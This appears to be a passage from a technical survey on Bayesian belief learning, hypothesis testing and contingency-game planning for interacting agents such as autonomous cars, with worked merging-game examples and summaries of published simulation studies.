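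If the condition holds, then for any margin ε there is a time after which the player's probability for each possible future course of play is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true probability. The players' behaviour also comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

A player meets the condition if it gives each of the other players' actual strategies a positive prior probability. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, and the probability can be very small. Suppose A gives B's actual strategy a prior of 1%. A's forecast is an average over all the strategies it considers, so the probability it gives to any sequence of actions is at least 1% of the true probability. If A's forecasts stayed wrong, the probability it gave to the actions B took would almost certainly keep shrinking relative to the true probability until it fell below 1%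 of it, which is impossible. A's errors must therefore die away, although the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

A can predict B's actions accurately without knowing B's type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, B cooperates whenever A cooperated in the previous round. If A defects, one type of B has a 10% chance of turning against A for good, and another type has a 50% chance. As long as A cooperates, the two types behave identically, so A predicts B perfectly but learns nothing about how B would respond to a defection.

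### Confident and wrong

Now suppose that B slows 70% of the time, which matches neither of the types A considers. If B slows in 14 of 20 meetings, A's odds on "patient" are 3¹⁴/7⁶, or about 41 to 1, which is a probability of nearly 98%. But a patient driver would fail to slow only 10% of the time, a third of B's true rate, so more evidence makes A more confident without making it more accurate.

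| Meetings | Times B slowed | A's probability for "patient" | A's predicted chance that B won't slow | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 7 | 86% | 18% | 30% |
| 20 | 14 | 97.6% | 11% | 30% |
| 40 | 28 | 99.9% | 10% | 30% |

A's forecast was more accurate before it had observed anything. Observation can therefore turn a good decision into a bad one. If each driver in the merging game loses 30 in a crash instead of 40, with the other payoffs unchanged, A should go first when it thinks the chance that B won't give way is below 4/32, or 12.5%. At the start, A predicts 40% and waits, which is right. After 20 meetings, it predicts 11% and goes, losing 9 on average when it would have lost 3.4 by waiting.

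Absolute continuity fails here because A is certain that B's long-run rate of slowing is either 90% or 30%, and so gives probability zero to B's actual rate. The failure is easy to miss because either type A considers possible for B could produce any finite run of slowings and failures to slow, so A never sees anything it thought impossible.

A ends up believing the other driver is whichever type fits the evidence less badly. For these two types, the dividing line is slowing about 64% of the time. Given enough meetings, A will become almost certain that a driver who slows 65% of the time is patient and that one who slows 63% of the time is hurried, although the two behave almost identically.

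### Mistakes that nothing exposes

A planner whose hypothesis set includes the truth can also stay wrong if it never sees the evidence that would correct it. Suppose A and C live on opposite sides of a busy junction, where the traffic light has a fixed setting that favours one side. Crossing takes 1 minute from the favoured side and 15 minutes from the other. Either driver can take a 10-minute detour instead. A is 90% sure that the light favours C's side, and C is 90% sure that it favours A's. A therefore expects the junction to take 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.6 minutes, and takes the detour. C reasons the same way and also takes the detour. Both detours take 10 minutes, as expected, and neither driver learns anything about the light.

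This is a self-confirming equilibrium. Each driver does what is best given its beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the light must favour one of the two, and that driver would save 9 minutes by using the junction. The equilibrium also depends on A and C having different priors. If they had shared a prior, at least one of them would have put its own chance of priority at 50% or more, expected the junction to take no more than 8 minutes, and tried it.

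Game theorists have proved that learning can end this way. Albrecht and colleagues report that Yaw Nyarko showed in 1998 that players with different priors may settle into play that is consistent with everyone's beliefs but is not a Nash equilibrium. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 2004 that players without a common prior may converge to a self-confirming equilibrium of the same kind. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not rule out the drivers' mistake, because it assumes players see everything the others do, and neither driver sees which side the light favours.

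One morning at the junction would settle the question. It would add 3.6 minutes to A's journey on average, with a 10% chance of saving 9 minutes on every later morning, so it is worth trying if A will make the journey more than four times afterward. A stays in the trap only if it plans one day at a time or thinks the experiment is too dangerous.

### Can everyone predict everyone?

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is harder to meet when every player is learning, because each player's hypothesis set must include the strategies of others who are learning about that player. This seems impossible in some games, such as matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's next move and respond to it, both would win the same round, which the rules don't allow.

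The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. But a player who expects the other to do this has no reason to randomise, since both sides of the coin are equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this point in a 2001 paper, adding a small random amount to each payoff so that a player would almost never value the two sides equally. A rational player then almost always has a better side and chooses it, which makes the player predictable. The other player either fails to learn this, or learns it and doesn't take advantage.

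John Nachbar reached a similar conclusion by looking at the set of strategies that the players consider possible. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out his result, no such set can have all these properties in games like matching pennies:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions.
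- For each strategy that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

For a long time, the only known sets with a grain of truth were small. In one example, two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then always defects. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the set. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

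Leike and colleagues solved the problem for a far larger set, which contains every strategy that a computer program could follow. A program that predicts its opponent by running the opponent's program may never finish, because the opponent is doing the same thing. To avoid this, they give all the programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output. A program can even query the oracle about which of two outputs it is itself more likely to produce, and then produce the other. Any definite answer would then be false. The oracle therefore answers at random with equal odds, which makes the two outputs equally likely, so neither answer is wrong.

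With the oracle's help, a program can work out a best response to any mixture of strategies in the set, and that response also belongs to the set. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not correctly state or fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that Bayesian players who know the game and share a reflective oracle converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, even in matching pennies.

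This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the set lacks one of Nachbar's properties. It contains a randomising strategy that asks the oracle about a different program in each round and, if that program is deterministic, does the opposite of what it would do. No deterministic strategy in the set can therefore match its moves in every round. Foster and Young's argument also fails here, because their random amounts could be any real numbers, which this framework does not allow, and because the oracle has enough freedom in its answers to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value.

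Bayesian learning can still fail if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe players with dogmatic priors, who think that leaving their routine would very probably bring zero reward forever. In their example, player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three and player 2 wins the third. Either could do better by responding to the other's pattern, but neither risks experimenting. Players avoid this failure if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore enough that the probability of each playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

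These theorems show that mutual learning is not self-contradictory, but they are far from a method two machines could use. A program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but it can't determine how close the approximation is. All the players must also use the same oracle. For machines built by different companies, that is as strong an assumption as a common prior, because the oracle fixes in advance the answers to questions on which their reasoning would otherwise be circular.

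### Partners whose type changes

Albrecht and colleagues take the more practical approach of controlling only one agent and asking how well it does with unfamiliar partners, who may not be rational or may not be learning. Their model, the stochastic Bayesian game, adds a changing environment to Harsanyi's types. Chance assigns the types in every round instead of only once before play begins. The players then choose their actions and receive payoffs, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on what they did. The game ends when they reach a state in which the task is complete.

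A type in this model specifies a complete way of behaving as well as preferences. It works like a computer program that takes in everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action, so a type can itself learn and adapt. The agent uses an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. With a single partner, HBA values each of its own possible actions a at

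E(a) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) Σ_b P(b | θ, history) Q(a, b),

where θ is a type, b is an action by the partner, and Q(a, b) is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. HBA updates its beliefs along each imagined future. It therefore counts the value of what an action would reveal, like a driver who tries the junction to learn about the light. This only helps if the true type is in the hypothesis set.

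Albrecht and colleagues compare three ways of calculating P(θ | history). One, the product posterior, is ordinary Bayesian updating, which multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions under a given type. They extend Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that the product posterior leads to accurate predictions if the partner keeps one type throughout and HBA gives every possible type a positive prior.

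Multiplying the probabilities fails when the partner's type changes. Suppose one type always takes action A, another always takes action B, and chance picks between them in every round. Once the partner has taken both actions, each type's product includes a zero for the action that type never takes. Both products are then zero, which leaves HBA without usable beliefs about the partner's type.

The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them, so one surprising action can't eliminate a type. In this example, it converges to the correct answer, that each type appears half the time. But it can converge to the wrong probabilities when two types could have taken the same action. If the partner always takes action A, and the alternative type chooses between A and B at random, the sum posterior settles on 2/3 for the true type when it should approach 1. Albrecht and colleagues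 prove that it converges to the right probabilities if, in the long run, the types stop having possible actions in common and stop acting randomly.

The two methods give very different results for the driver who slows 70% of the time. After 14 slowings in 20 meetings, "patient" scores 14 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1 = 13.2 and "hurried" scores 14 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.7 = 8.4. The sum posterior therefore puts 61% on "patient" and gives a 33% chance that B will fail to slow, close to the true 30%. This method avoids false confidence here, but it also rules out justified confidence. If the driver really were patient, it would put no more than about 71% on "patient" in the long run, and would predict a 28% failure rate when the true one is 10%.

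Neither method detects links between partners' types. Suppose HBA has two partners, and whenever one is the type that takes action A, the other is the type that takes action B. The sum posterior treats each partner separately and gives all four combinations a probability of 25%, although two of them never occur. The correlated posterior keeps a score for each combination of types, so it can learn such patterns under the same conditions on overlap and randomness. However, it requires much more computation. With five partners and ten types each, HBA has to track 100,000 combinations instead of 50 separate types.

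### Why first impressions last

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the choice of prior matters when the true type is in the set, since evidence can quickly outweigh a prior. They used 78 repeated games, which cover all the essentially different ways two players with two actions each can rank the four possible outcomes. They compared ten methods of setting HBA's prior over ten possible partner types, one of which was correct. Some partners followed a randomly generated type for 100 rounds, while others tried to learn HBA's behaviour over 10,000 rounds.

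HBA often identified its partner's type within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually within 20. Its prior could still make a significant difference to its long-run payoffs. The prior affected HBA's opening moves, which influenced its partner's behavior and, in turn, HBA's later choices. By the time HBA had the right belief, the two could already be in a pattern that was hard to leave.

Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because HBA could find a way to steer the game back to a better outcome. But it sometimes increased the effect. When types differ only in the distant future, HBA with a short planning horizon opens the same way whatever its prior, while HBA with a longer horizon accounts for the difference when choosing its opening moves.

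HBA consistently earned more when its prior favoured the types from which it could earn the most, even though the prior had no influence on which type its partner actually was. A different one, the Stackelberg prior, consistently led to higher payoffs for the partner and a higher, more fairly shared total. A prior that favoured a random half of the types was not consistently better or worse than one that treated all types equally, so the benefits did not come simply from concentrating on fewer types.

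Albrecht and colleagues suggest that an optimistic prior helps because HBA starts with actions that would lead to a good outcome if the prior is right, and quickly corrects its beliefs if it is not. That explanation depends on the true type being in the set, as it always was in these experiments, and on early mistakes being tolerable. An optimistic prior is much less attractive for a driver who may crash at the first encounter.

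### Getting the job done with the wrong types

An agent can sometimes complete its task with an incorrect hypothesis set. Suppose a partner alternates between left and right, and HBA only needs to match its partner's direction once. HBA considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so HBA succeeds by then.

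Now suppose HBA's only hypothesis is that its partner alternates, starting with right. HBA's prediction is wrong in every round, so it always chooses the opposite direction from its partner, expecting each time to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a hypothesis set critical if it can trap an agent in a loop like this, where the agent keeps doing what it thinks will complete the task when a different action would actually complete it. The fixed beliefs of the deadlocked cars in the lane-change study had much the same effect.

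An ideal version of HBA would always know every player's type. If the hypothesis set isn't critical and HBA only chooses actions that have some chance of leading to success, HBA has a chance of completing any task that the ideal version might complete. If HBA also reaches only situations that the ideal version might reach, it is certain to complete any task that the ideal version is certain to complete.

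The strongest guarantee is that HBA is as likely as the ideal version to finish the task within any given time. This holds if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the two processes, meaning that their situations can be matched up so that both move between corresponding situations with the same probabilities. The match concerns progress on the task, so HBA can misjudge its partner in any way that doesn't affect that progress. Efficient programs can check for a bisimulation, but the check requires the partner's true type, so it is only useful before the interaction, for partners that a designer can already describe.

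### Testing a belief during play

Once the interaction has begun, an agent needs some way to find out whether all its hypotheses are wrong. The probabilities it assigns to them won't reveal this, because they only compare the hypotheses with one another. A's 98% for "patient" means that "patient" explains B's behaviour much better than "hurried" does, but both may explain it badly.

A simple count is more informative. If B were patient, it would fail to slow twice in 20 meetings on average, but it has failed six times. A patient driver would fail at least six times in only about 1.1% of such runs. If B continues at the same rate and fails 12 times in 40 meetings, the figure drops to about 0.04%. Over these meetings, A becomes more confident that B is patient, even though the evidence against that belief is also growing.

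Counting works here because a patient driver has the same chance of slowing at every meeting. A partner who reacts to events has different chances of each action from round to round, so Albrecht and colleagues developed a more general test. The agent uses its hypothesis to simulate what the partner might have done in each past round. It then scores the real and simulated actions by how well they fit the hypothesis, and takes the difference. The agent runs more simulations to estimate how large this difference tends to be when the hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis if the real difference is too extreme.

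The test fits a curve to the simulated differences and divides the height of the curve at the real difference by its height at the peak. It rejects the hypothesis if the result is below 0.01. If the curve is a normal distribution, a difference this extreme occurs by chance only about 0.24% of the time, so the test rejects less readily than one at the usual 1% significance level.

Albrecht and colleagues first tried the test on partners whose action probabilities were random in every round and did not depend on what had happened before. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, giving the agent a correct hypothesis in half of them and a wrong one in the rest. The test often gave the right verdict in close to 100% of rounds, whether the partner had 2, 10 or 20 actions to choose from. With only 10 simulated sequences, it was still right in 90% of rounds on average, and increasing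 the number from 50 to 100 made hardly any difference. Each round took less than 10 milliseconds of computing time.

However, one score was very poor at detecting wrong hypotheses when used alone. It compared how often the partner took each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it, and random partners all take each action about equally often in the long run. Combining it with scores that assessed each round separately mostly solved the problem, though one combination became slower to reject wrong hypotheses as the number of actions increased.

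Partners who adapted to the agent's behaviour were harder to test. The test still did well when the hypothesis was correct, but had mixed results when the hypothesis was wrong. If a partner would respond differently from the hypothesis only in situations that the agent's actions never create, no analysis of the record can find the error. When the agent acted at random, it saw more of its partner's possible responses, and accuracy improved significantly. Accuracy remained fairly low for partners controlled by small neural networks, partly because some of the networks behaved almost identically.

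Behaving randomly would be a risky way to learn about other drivers. But an agent that avoids dangerous situations gets little evidence about what others would do in them, and those are often the situations where it most needs to predict correctly.

### Announcements that turn out to be false

Agents could announce their aims instead of inferring each other's from behaviour. In *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues, 2022), simulated cars do this by radio. Each car broadcasts a cost function describing its aims, and the others use it to find a Nash equilibrium and plan their routes. In some simulations, one car broadcasts a false cost function.

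The other cars begin by trusting the announcement completely, but they also have one or more alternative hypotheses. Every few steps, they work out how the cars would have moved under each hypothesis and measure how far this is from what happened. They then assign each hypothesis a weight that is inversely proportional to its error, and combine the new weights with the old ones:

updated weight = (1 − γ) × old weight + γ × new weight.

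The update rate γ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the cars revise their beliefs. They plan around whichever hypothesis has the greatest weight.

Chahine and colleagues call this a Bayesian filter, but unlike ordinary Bayesian updating, it lets an alternative that starts at zero gain weight as soon as it gets any share of the new weights. An ordinary Bayesian who was certain that the announcement was true could never come to doubt it. Suppose the alternative fits nine times as well as the announcement, so that its new weight is 0.9 at every update. With γ = 0.6, its updated weight is 0.54 after one update, and the car changes its plan. With γ = 0.2, the updated weight rises through 0.18, 0.32 and 0.44 to 0.53, so the change takes four updates.

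That delay can matter a great deal when cars are close together. In one simulation, a fast car came up behind a slower one that had falsely announced that it would move to the right. When the fast car relied only on the announcement, it kept trying to pass on the left and repeatedly bumped the slower car until it had pushed it aside. With γ = 0.6, the fast car detected that the slower one wasn't moving over and passed smoothly on the right. At a four-way intersection, a car turned left after misleading the others about how aggressively it would drive. A second car that relied on this false information drove into the turning car's path, and they collided. With γ = 0.4, the second car detected that the turning car wasn't braking and accelerated out of the way.

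When the update rate was high enough, the cars recognised the true aim in time and kept more than the collision distance apart. Chahine and colleagues found that it was best to identify the true aim before the cars began to react to each other. This left more time to change course and made the cars' movements easier to interpret, since when a car swerves to avoid another, its movement reveals little about its aim.

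These simulations included the deceptive car's true aim among the alternatives. Chahine and colleagues also repeated the overtaking manoeuvre with three inexact alternatives. The closest one correctly assumed that the slow car would stay in the left lane, but underestimated by a factor of four how strongly it preferred to keep to the centre of the lane. The cars then avoided a collision only when γ was above 0.8. At rates that high, more than four fifths of the weight comes from the latest few steps, so the car reacts quickly, but a brief wobble could also mislead it.

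In a larger test, a car merged into a lane, with random starting positions and random errors in steering and acceleration. A car already in the lane announced that it would give way, falsely in 100 runs and truthfully in another 100. The merging car considered only the announced aim, only two alternatives, or all three.

| Aims considered by the merging car | False announcement: risky runs | False announcement: crashes | True announcement: risky runs | True announcement: crashes |
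|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced aim only | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two alternatives only | 2% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| All three | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A run was risky if two cars came within 30% of the collision distance. Trusting the announcement alone was clearly worse when it was false. But the only crashes happened when the announcement was true and the merging car ignored it. Neither of the two alternatives was close to the other car's real aim, so the hypothesis set lacked the true type. Two crashes in 100 runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can be safer with an unreliable source of information than without it, if it checks that information against what it observes.

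The results do not show how well the method would work against deliberate deception. Chahine and colleagues studied faulty messages in a cooperative network, and the car with the false announcement pursued its real aim openly from the start. A deceptive driver could behave exactly as announced until the others had committed themselves. Until then, the others' observations would confirm the false announcement, and a high update rate would not help.

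## How can an agent hedge between several guesses about what the other wants?

An agent often has to act while it is still unsure what another agent wants. A driver joining a motorway may have only a few seconds to decide, and the driver already in the lane may have done nothing yet that reveals their preferences. The planner then has to choose an action while its belief is still spread over several types of driver.

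An agent can plan as though its most likely guess were certain. It can also choose the single plan that does best on average, weighting each guess by its probability. A third option is a plan that branches, with first moves that suit every guess and later moves that depend on what the other agent turns out to want.

In the merging game, suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is patient. If A plans for the most likely type, it goes first and loses 16 on average, because there is a 40% chance of a crash. If A averages over both types, it waits and loses 3.2 on average. Going is better than waiting only when the chance that B is patient is above about 90.5%, but a planner that acts on the most likely type goes whenever that chance is above 50%, because it ignores how bad a wrong guess would be.

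### Creeping forward

Now give A a third action. It can creep towards the gap, finish the merge if B holds back, and drop in behind if B comes through. Creeping gives A −1 if B waits, because of the short delay, and −3 if B goes, because A has to brake. Suppose B still follows the convention, so that a patient B waits and a hurried B goes. If q is the probability of "patient", A's average payoff from creeping is

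−q − 3(1 − q) = −3 + 2q.

This beats waiting, which gives −2 − 2q, when q is above 0.25, and beats going, which gives −40 + 40q, when q is below 37/38 (about 0.974).

| A's probability for "patient" | Go | Wait | Creep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −32.00 | −2.40 | −2.60 |
| 0.60 | −16.00 | −3.20 | −1.80 |
| 0.95 | −2.00 | −3.90 | −1.10 |
| 0.99 | −0.40 | −3.98 | −1.02 |

At 0.95, A previously did best by going, and crashed if B was in a hurry. Creeping now does better on average than going (−1.10 against −2.00), and A loses only 3 if B is in a hurry.

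If A creeps, its regret (the payoff it loses compared with the best action it could have taken) is 1 whatever B does. If B waits, A could have had 0 by going, and if B goes, A could have had −2 by waiting. Regret can reach 38 from going and 4 from waiting. Creeping therefore also protects A when B acts on a mistaken idea of what A believes, since A needs to know only that B is coming through, not why. Such mistakes caused every failure to coordinate in the original game.

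Hedging can also make a bad forecast harmless. In the earlier example, a driver who slowed 70% of the time led A to predict 89%, so A went when it should have waited. If A can also creep forward, and a crash still counts as a loss of 30, creeping is the best choice at both 70% and 89%. At the true rate of 70%, A would lose an average of 1.6 by creeping, 3.4 by waiting and 9 by going.

A stops hedging once it is more than 97.4% sure that B is patient, so it is unprotected if that belief is wrong. Creeping also protects A only if A sees what B is doing in time to drop back. If A is already in the lane when B's aim becomes clear, creeping is as dangerous as going.

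### Contingency games

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) presents the contingency game, a planning method that takes into account when the agent will learn which guess is right. In the main example, a robot car approaches a pedestrian who is in the middle of the road and may continue to the right or turn back to the left. The car must pass behind the pedestrian, so it needs to know which way the pedestrian is going.

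The robot starts with a list of possible types θ and a probability b(θ) for each. It plans one trajectory for itself under each type, written z_θ, and predicts one for the pedestrian, written h_θ. It chooses its own trajectories to minimise its expected cost,

Σ_θ b(θ) J(z_θ, h_θ),

where J is the robot's cost function. Each trajectory must also be safe against the pedestrian it is meant for.

The robot has a plan for each aim the pedestrian might have, but it doesn't yet know which aim the pedestrian has. Peters and colleagues therefore require the first t_b − 1 moves to be the same in every plan. The branching time, t_b, is the step at which the robot expects to know the pedestrian's aim. From then on, the plans can differ.

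The pedestrian also reacts to the robot car. Each imagined pedestrian chooses the trajectory that minimises its own cost, given what the robot would do when facing that type of pedestrian. The robot solves all these problems together by looking for a Nash equilibrium between itself and the imagined pedestrians.

The probabilities affect the robot's objective but not its safety constraints. An unlikely type has little influence on how fast or smoothly the robot tries to travel, but the robot must still have a safe plan for meeting it. In the merging game, by contrast, A accepts a chance of a crash if it is small enough.

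Both of the simpler approaches are special cases of this method. If t_b = 1, the plans share no moves, and each is what the robot would do if it knew the pedestrian's aim. The robot has to commit to one, usually the plan for the likeliest type. When left and right are equally probable, this puts it on a collision course half the time. If t_b = T, where T is the last step of the plan, the plan never branches. The robot must find a single sequence of moves that is safe for every type, so it treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard.

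If the plan branches at an intermediate time, the robot can slow down a little and keep both options open. Peters and colleagues compared plans of 25 0.2-second steps for 70 starting positions of the pedestrian. Plans that branched at step 5 did better on average than plans that never branched. The advantage was especially clear when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road, because they would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, whichever side they chose.

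The robot has to estimate the branching time. For each type, it simulates the pedestrian moving exactly as predicted and updates its belief after each step until the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold. It then uses the latest of these times as its estimate. With two types, Peters and colleagues' threshold corresponds to being about 96% sure of one of them. In the merging game, A would still keep creeping at that level of certainty.

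The estimated branching time can be too early, because people hesitate and change course. The robot therefore carries out only the first move of its plan, observes what happens, updates its belief and plans again. If it still can't tell what the pedestrian wants, it can postpone the branching.

### Is the branching plan safer?

Peters and colleagues tested the method in simulations of the pedestrian crossing and of a motorway, where the robot tried to overtake a car that might change lanes. They varied the starting positions and how closely people's behaviour followed the predictions. The robot always initially assigned equal probability to each possible aim.

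Two of the planners made a single prediction. One acted on the most likely aim, and the other assumed that everyone would keep a constant velocity. Both failed significantly more often than the planners that hedged, all of which failed in fewer than 1% of runs. In some runs, the first few observations favoured the wrong aim, and the planner that acted on the most likely one hit the pedestrian or the other car.

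The plan that never branched also stayed below 1%, so branching made the robot more efficient but not safer. The advantage of branching depended on a good estimate of the branching time. A version that always expected to be certain one step ahead did worse than the one that estimated this time, and a version that was given the true time did better.

In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, Schweppe and Schmuck (2025) ran contingency games on a small wheeled robot, which recalculated its plan 20 times a second. The robot had to enter a region of the floor without ever sharing it with a second robot, which entered after 12 seconds and left after 25. Without the contingency game, the first robot drove straight in and broke the rule when the other arrived. The game let it anticipate the other's arrival and go elsewhere, then set off for the region as soon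 as it expected the other to leave.

This shows that the method can run on a real robot, but the test covered only one scenario and used another robot instead of a person. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of branching from the benefit of predicting the other robot at all. Part of the speed came from a new solver that replaces strict constraints with penalties for breaking them. On a crosswalk problem with 25 steps, the new solver took 0.006 seconds on average, while two existing solvers took more than a second. Its trajectories differed slightly from theirs.

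### Where the belief comes from

A contingency game needs a list of possible aims and a probability for each. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that instead learns from recordings of agents' behavior which aims are common. The method can represent a continuous range of aims, such as every point a driver might be heading for.

One method trains two neural networks. One turns 15 steps of observed movement into a probability distribution over some hidden variables, and the other turns a sample of those variables into a possible goal. A game solver then calculates how a driver with that goal would have moved. Training adjusts the networks until the calculated movements resemble the recorded ones, so nobody has to label the recordings with the drivers' real goals. After training, the networks can produce 1,000 possible goals in about 7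 milliseconds without solving any games.

The learned prior matters most when the other agent has revealed little. A driver approaching an intersection moves in much the same way whether they are about to turn left or go straight. Many methods pick whichever goal best fits the observed movement and ignore how common that goal is. In one simulation, such a planner predicted that the other driver would go straight, detected the left turn too late and crashed.

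Liu and colleagues compared five planners in 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection. They also ran a planner that knew the other driver's goal, and counted a run as a collision if the two cars came closer than they ever did in that planner's runs, so some of the "collisions" may have been near misses. The table gives the collision rates when the other driver turned left.

| How the robot used its information | Other driver passed first | Robot passed first |
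|---|---|---|
| Minimised average cost over the likely goals | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Acted on the most probable goal, using the learned prior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Acted on the best-fitting goal, searching from a random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Acted on the best-fitting goal, searching from a draw from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Drew a goal from the prior and never revised it | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Most of the improvement came from a better belief. A planner that acted on a single guess did almost as well as one that averaged, provided the guess combined the prior with the observations. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 runs, so 0.78% would be a single collision. Those in the second column are consistent with 580 runs, with 5 collisions for averaging and 13 for acting on the most probable goal. This is better evidence for averaging, but the difference is still small.

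Acting on the most probable goal also sometimes made both cars accelerate and then both brake when they reached the intersection at almost the same time. Averaging avoided this problem, but in several runs where the other driver went straight on and there was no danger, unneeded caution hurt the robot's performance.

These tests favoured the learned prior, because the simulated drivers' goals came from the same distribution as the training data. A robot trained in one city and used in another might start with an inaccurate prior. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) extends the method to use visual cues as well as movement. This should help most when another agent has just come into view and there is no movement history to learn from.

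### When the other agent is guessing too

In a contingency game, only the robot is uncertain. It makes a plan for each aim the pedestrian might have, and assumes that a pedestrian with that aim would react to the matching plan as though they already knew the robot would follow it. The simulated drivers in Liu and colleagues' tests also knew the true game, but a real person may be just as unsure about the robot as it is about them.

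This can mislead the robot about what the person wants. In the merging game, a hurried B waits if it thinks A is about to go because A has mistaken it for a patient driver. If A assumes that B knows what A believes, it will take B's waiting as a sign of patience. A's mistake then causes the behaviour that seems to confirm it.

In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) have each agent model what the other has learned so far. Car A estimates how aggressive car B is, and also how aggressive B currently thinks A is. When A predicts B's next move, it uses the second estimate instead of its own actual aggressiveness, which B doesn't know.

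In one of their tests, two agents land a craft together. One controls its angle and knows only the horizontal position of the landing site. The other controls its thrust and knows only the vertical position. When each assumed that the other knew both positions, they landed in the wrong place, although they wanted the same thing. When each took the other's learning into account, they landed much closer to the target.

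Soltanian and Zhang also simulated 300 pairs of cars crossing an intersection. There were no collisions when the cars knew each other's aggressiveness, and 12 when each car wrongly assumed that its own aggressiveness was known to the other. Collisions fell to 4 when each car modelled the other's learning. The cars still had to act on their estimates before these were accurate, and they did not hedge.

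The cars did better when they also tried to show each other how aggressive they were. Soltanian and Zhang added a penalty, η(θ̂ − θ)², to the objective each car minimizes, where θ is the car's real aggressiveness, θ̂ is the other car's estimate of it, and η is the penalty's weight. There was one collision with η = 0.1 and none with η = 1 or 10. These counts are small, and zero collisions in 300 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

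The method assumes that an agent knows how the other learns, instead of assuming that the other is fully informed. Each car needs to know the other's learning rule and starting estimates. If both cars start with the same estimates, they perform the same calculation throughout, so neither can be wrong about what the other has learned. This is feasible for cars designed to work together, but a car can't look up how a human driver learns.

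### More than one uncertain partner

The original contingency game has one branching time, at which the robot learns everyone's aim at once. This causes a problem when one pedestrian is close by and another is further away. If the robot branches when the nearer pedestrian's aim becomes clear, it has to assume it knows the other's aim too. If it waits until both aims are clear, it can't use what it has learned about the nearer pedestrian until then.

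*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) lets the plan branch several times. If two pedestrians each have two possible aims, the robot has four plans that all begin with the same moves. The plans split into two pairs when the robot expects to know the first pedestrian's aim, and each pair splits again when the robot expects to know the second's. The second split can come at different times in different branches, because what the first pedestrian does may affect how soon the robot can predict the second.

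They tested this in 100 simulated crossings where the second pedestrian started moving later than the first. The robot succeeded if it passed both in time without coming too close to either. It succeeded in 66 runs with a single branching time and in 94 with several. Both versions succeeded in 62 runs, while 32 runs succeeded only with several branching times and 4 only with a single one. In the runs where both succeeded, the robot's costs were 15% lower with several branching times.

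Most of the difficult cases involved two pedestrians close together with opposite aims. Sometimes the robot stopped because its earlier moves had left it no safe way past the second pedestrian. In other cases, the solver did not get close enough to a solution, and the robot came too near a pedestrian. A branching plan is safe only if the robot can calculate it accurately enough in the time available.

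Planning with multiple branches averaged 0.46 seconds per step, down from 1.72 seconds with a single branching time. But each simulation step represented only 0.2 seconds, so even the faster version would fall behind in real time. Each extra agent also multiplies the number of plans. Four cars with two possible aims each require 16 plans, and ten would require 1,024. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also identifies computing time as a limit on such games in dense traffic, although it describes newer methods that can solve some of them in real time.

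### Acting to find out

A contingency planner expects to learn the other agent's aim, but it treats the time when it will learn this (the branching time) as fixed while it chooses its moves. So it doesn't look for actions that would make the aim clear sooner, such as edging forward early in traffic to see whether the car behind makes room.

In the merging game, if A knew B's type before choosing, it would go in front of a patient B and wait for a hurried one, for an average payoff of −2 + 2q. Creeping gives −3 + 2q, so finding out B's type first is worth exactly 1 when creeping is A's best action, and at most 1 at any other probability. Without the option to creep, finding out could be worth as much as 3.6. An agent that can hedge with little loss therefore has less need to investigate what the other wants, and should not take large risks to do so.

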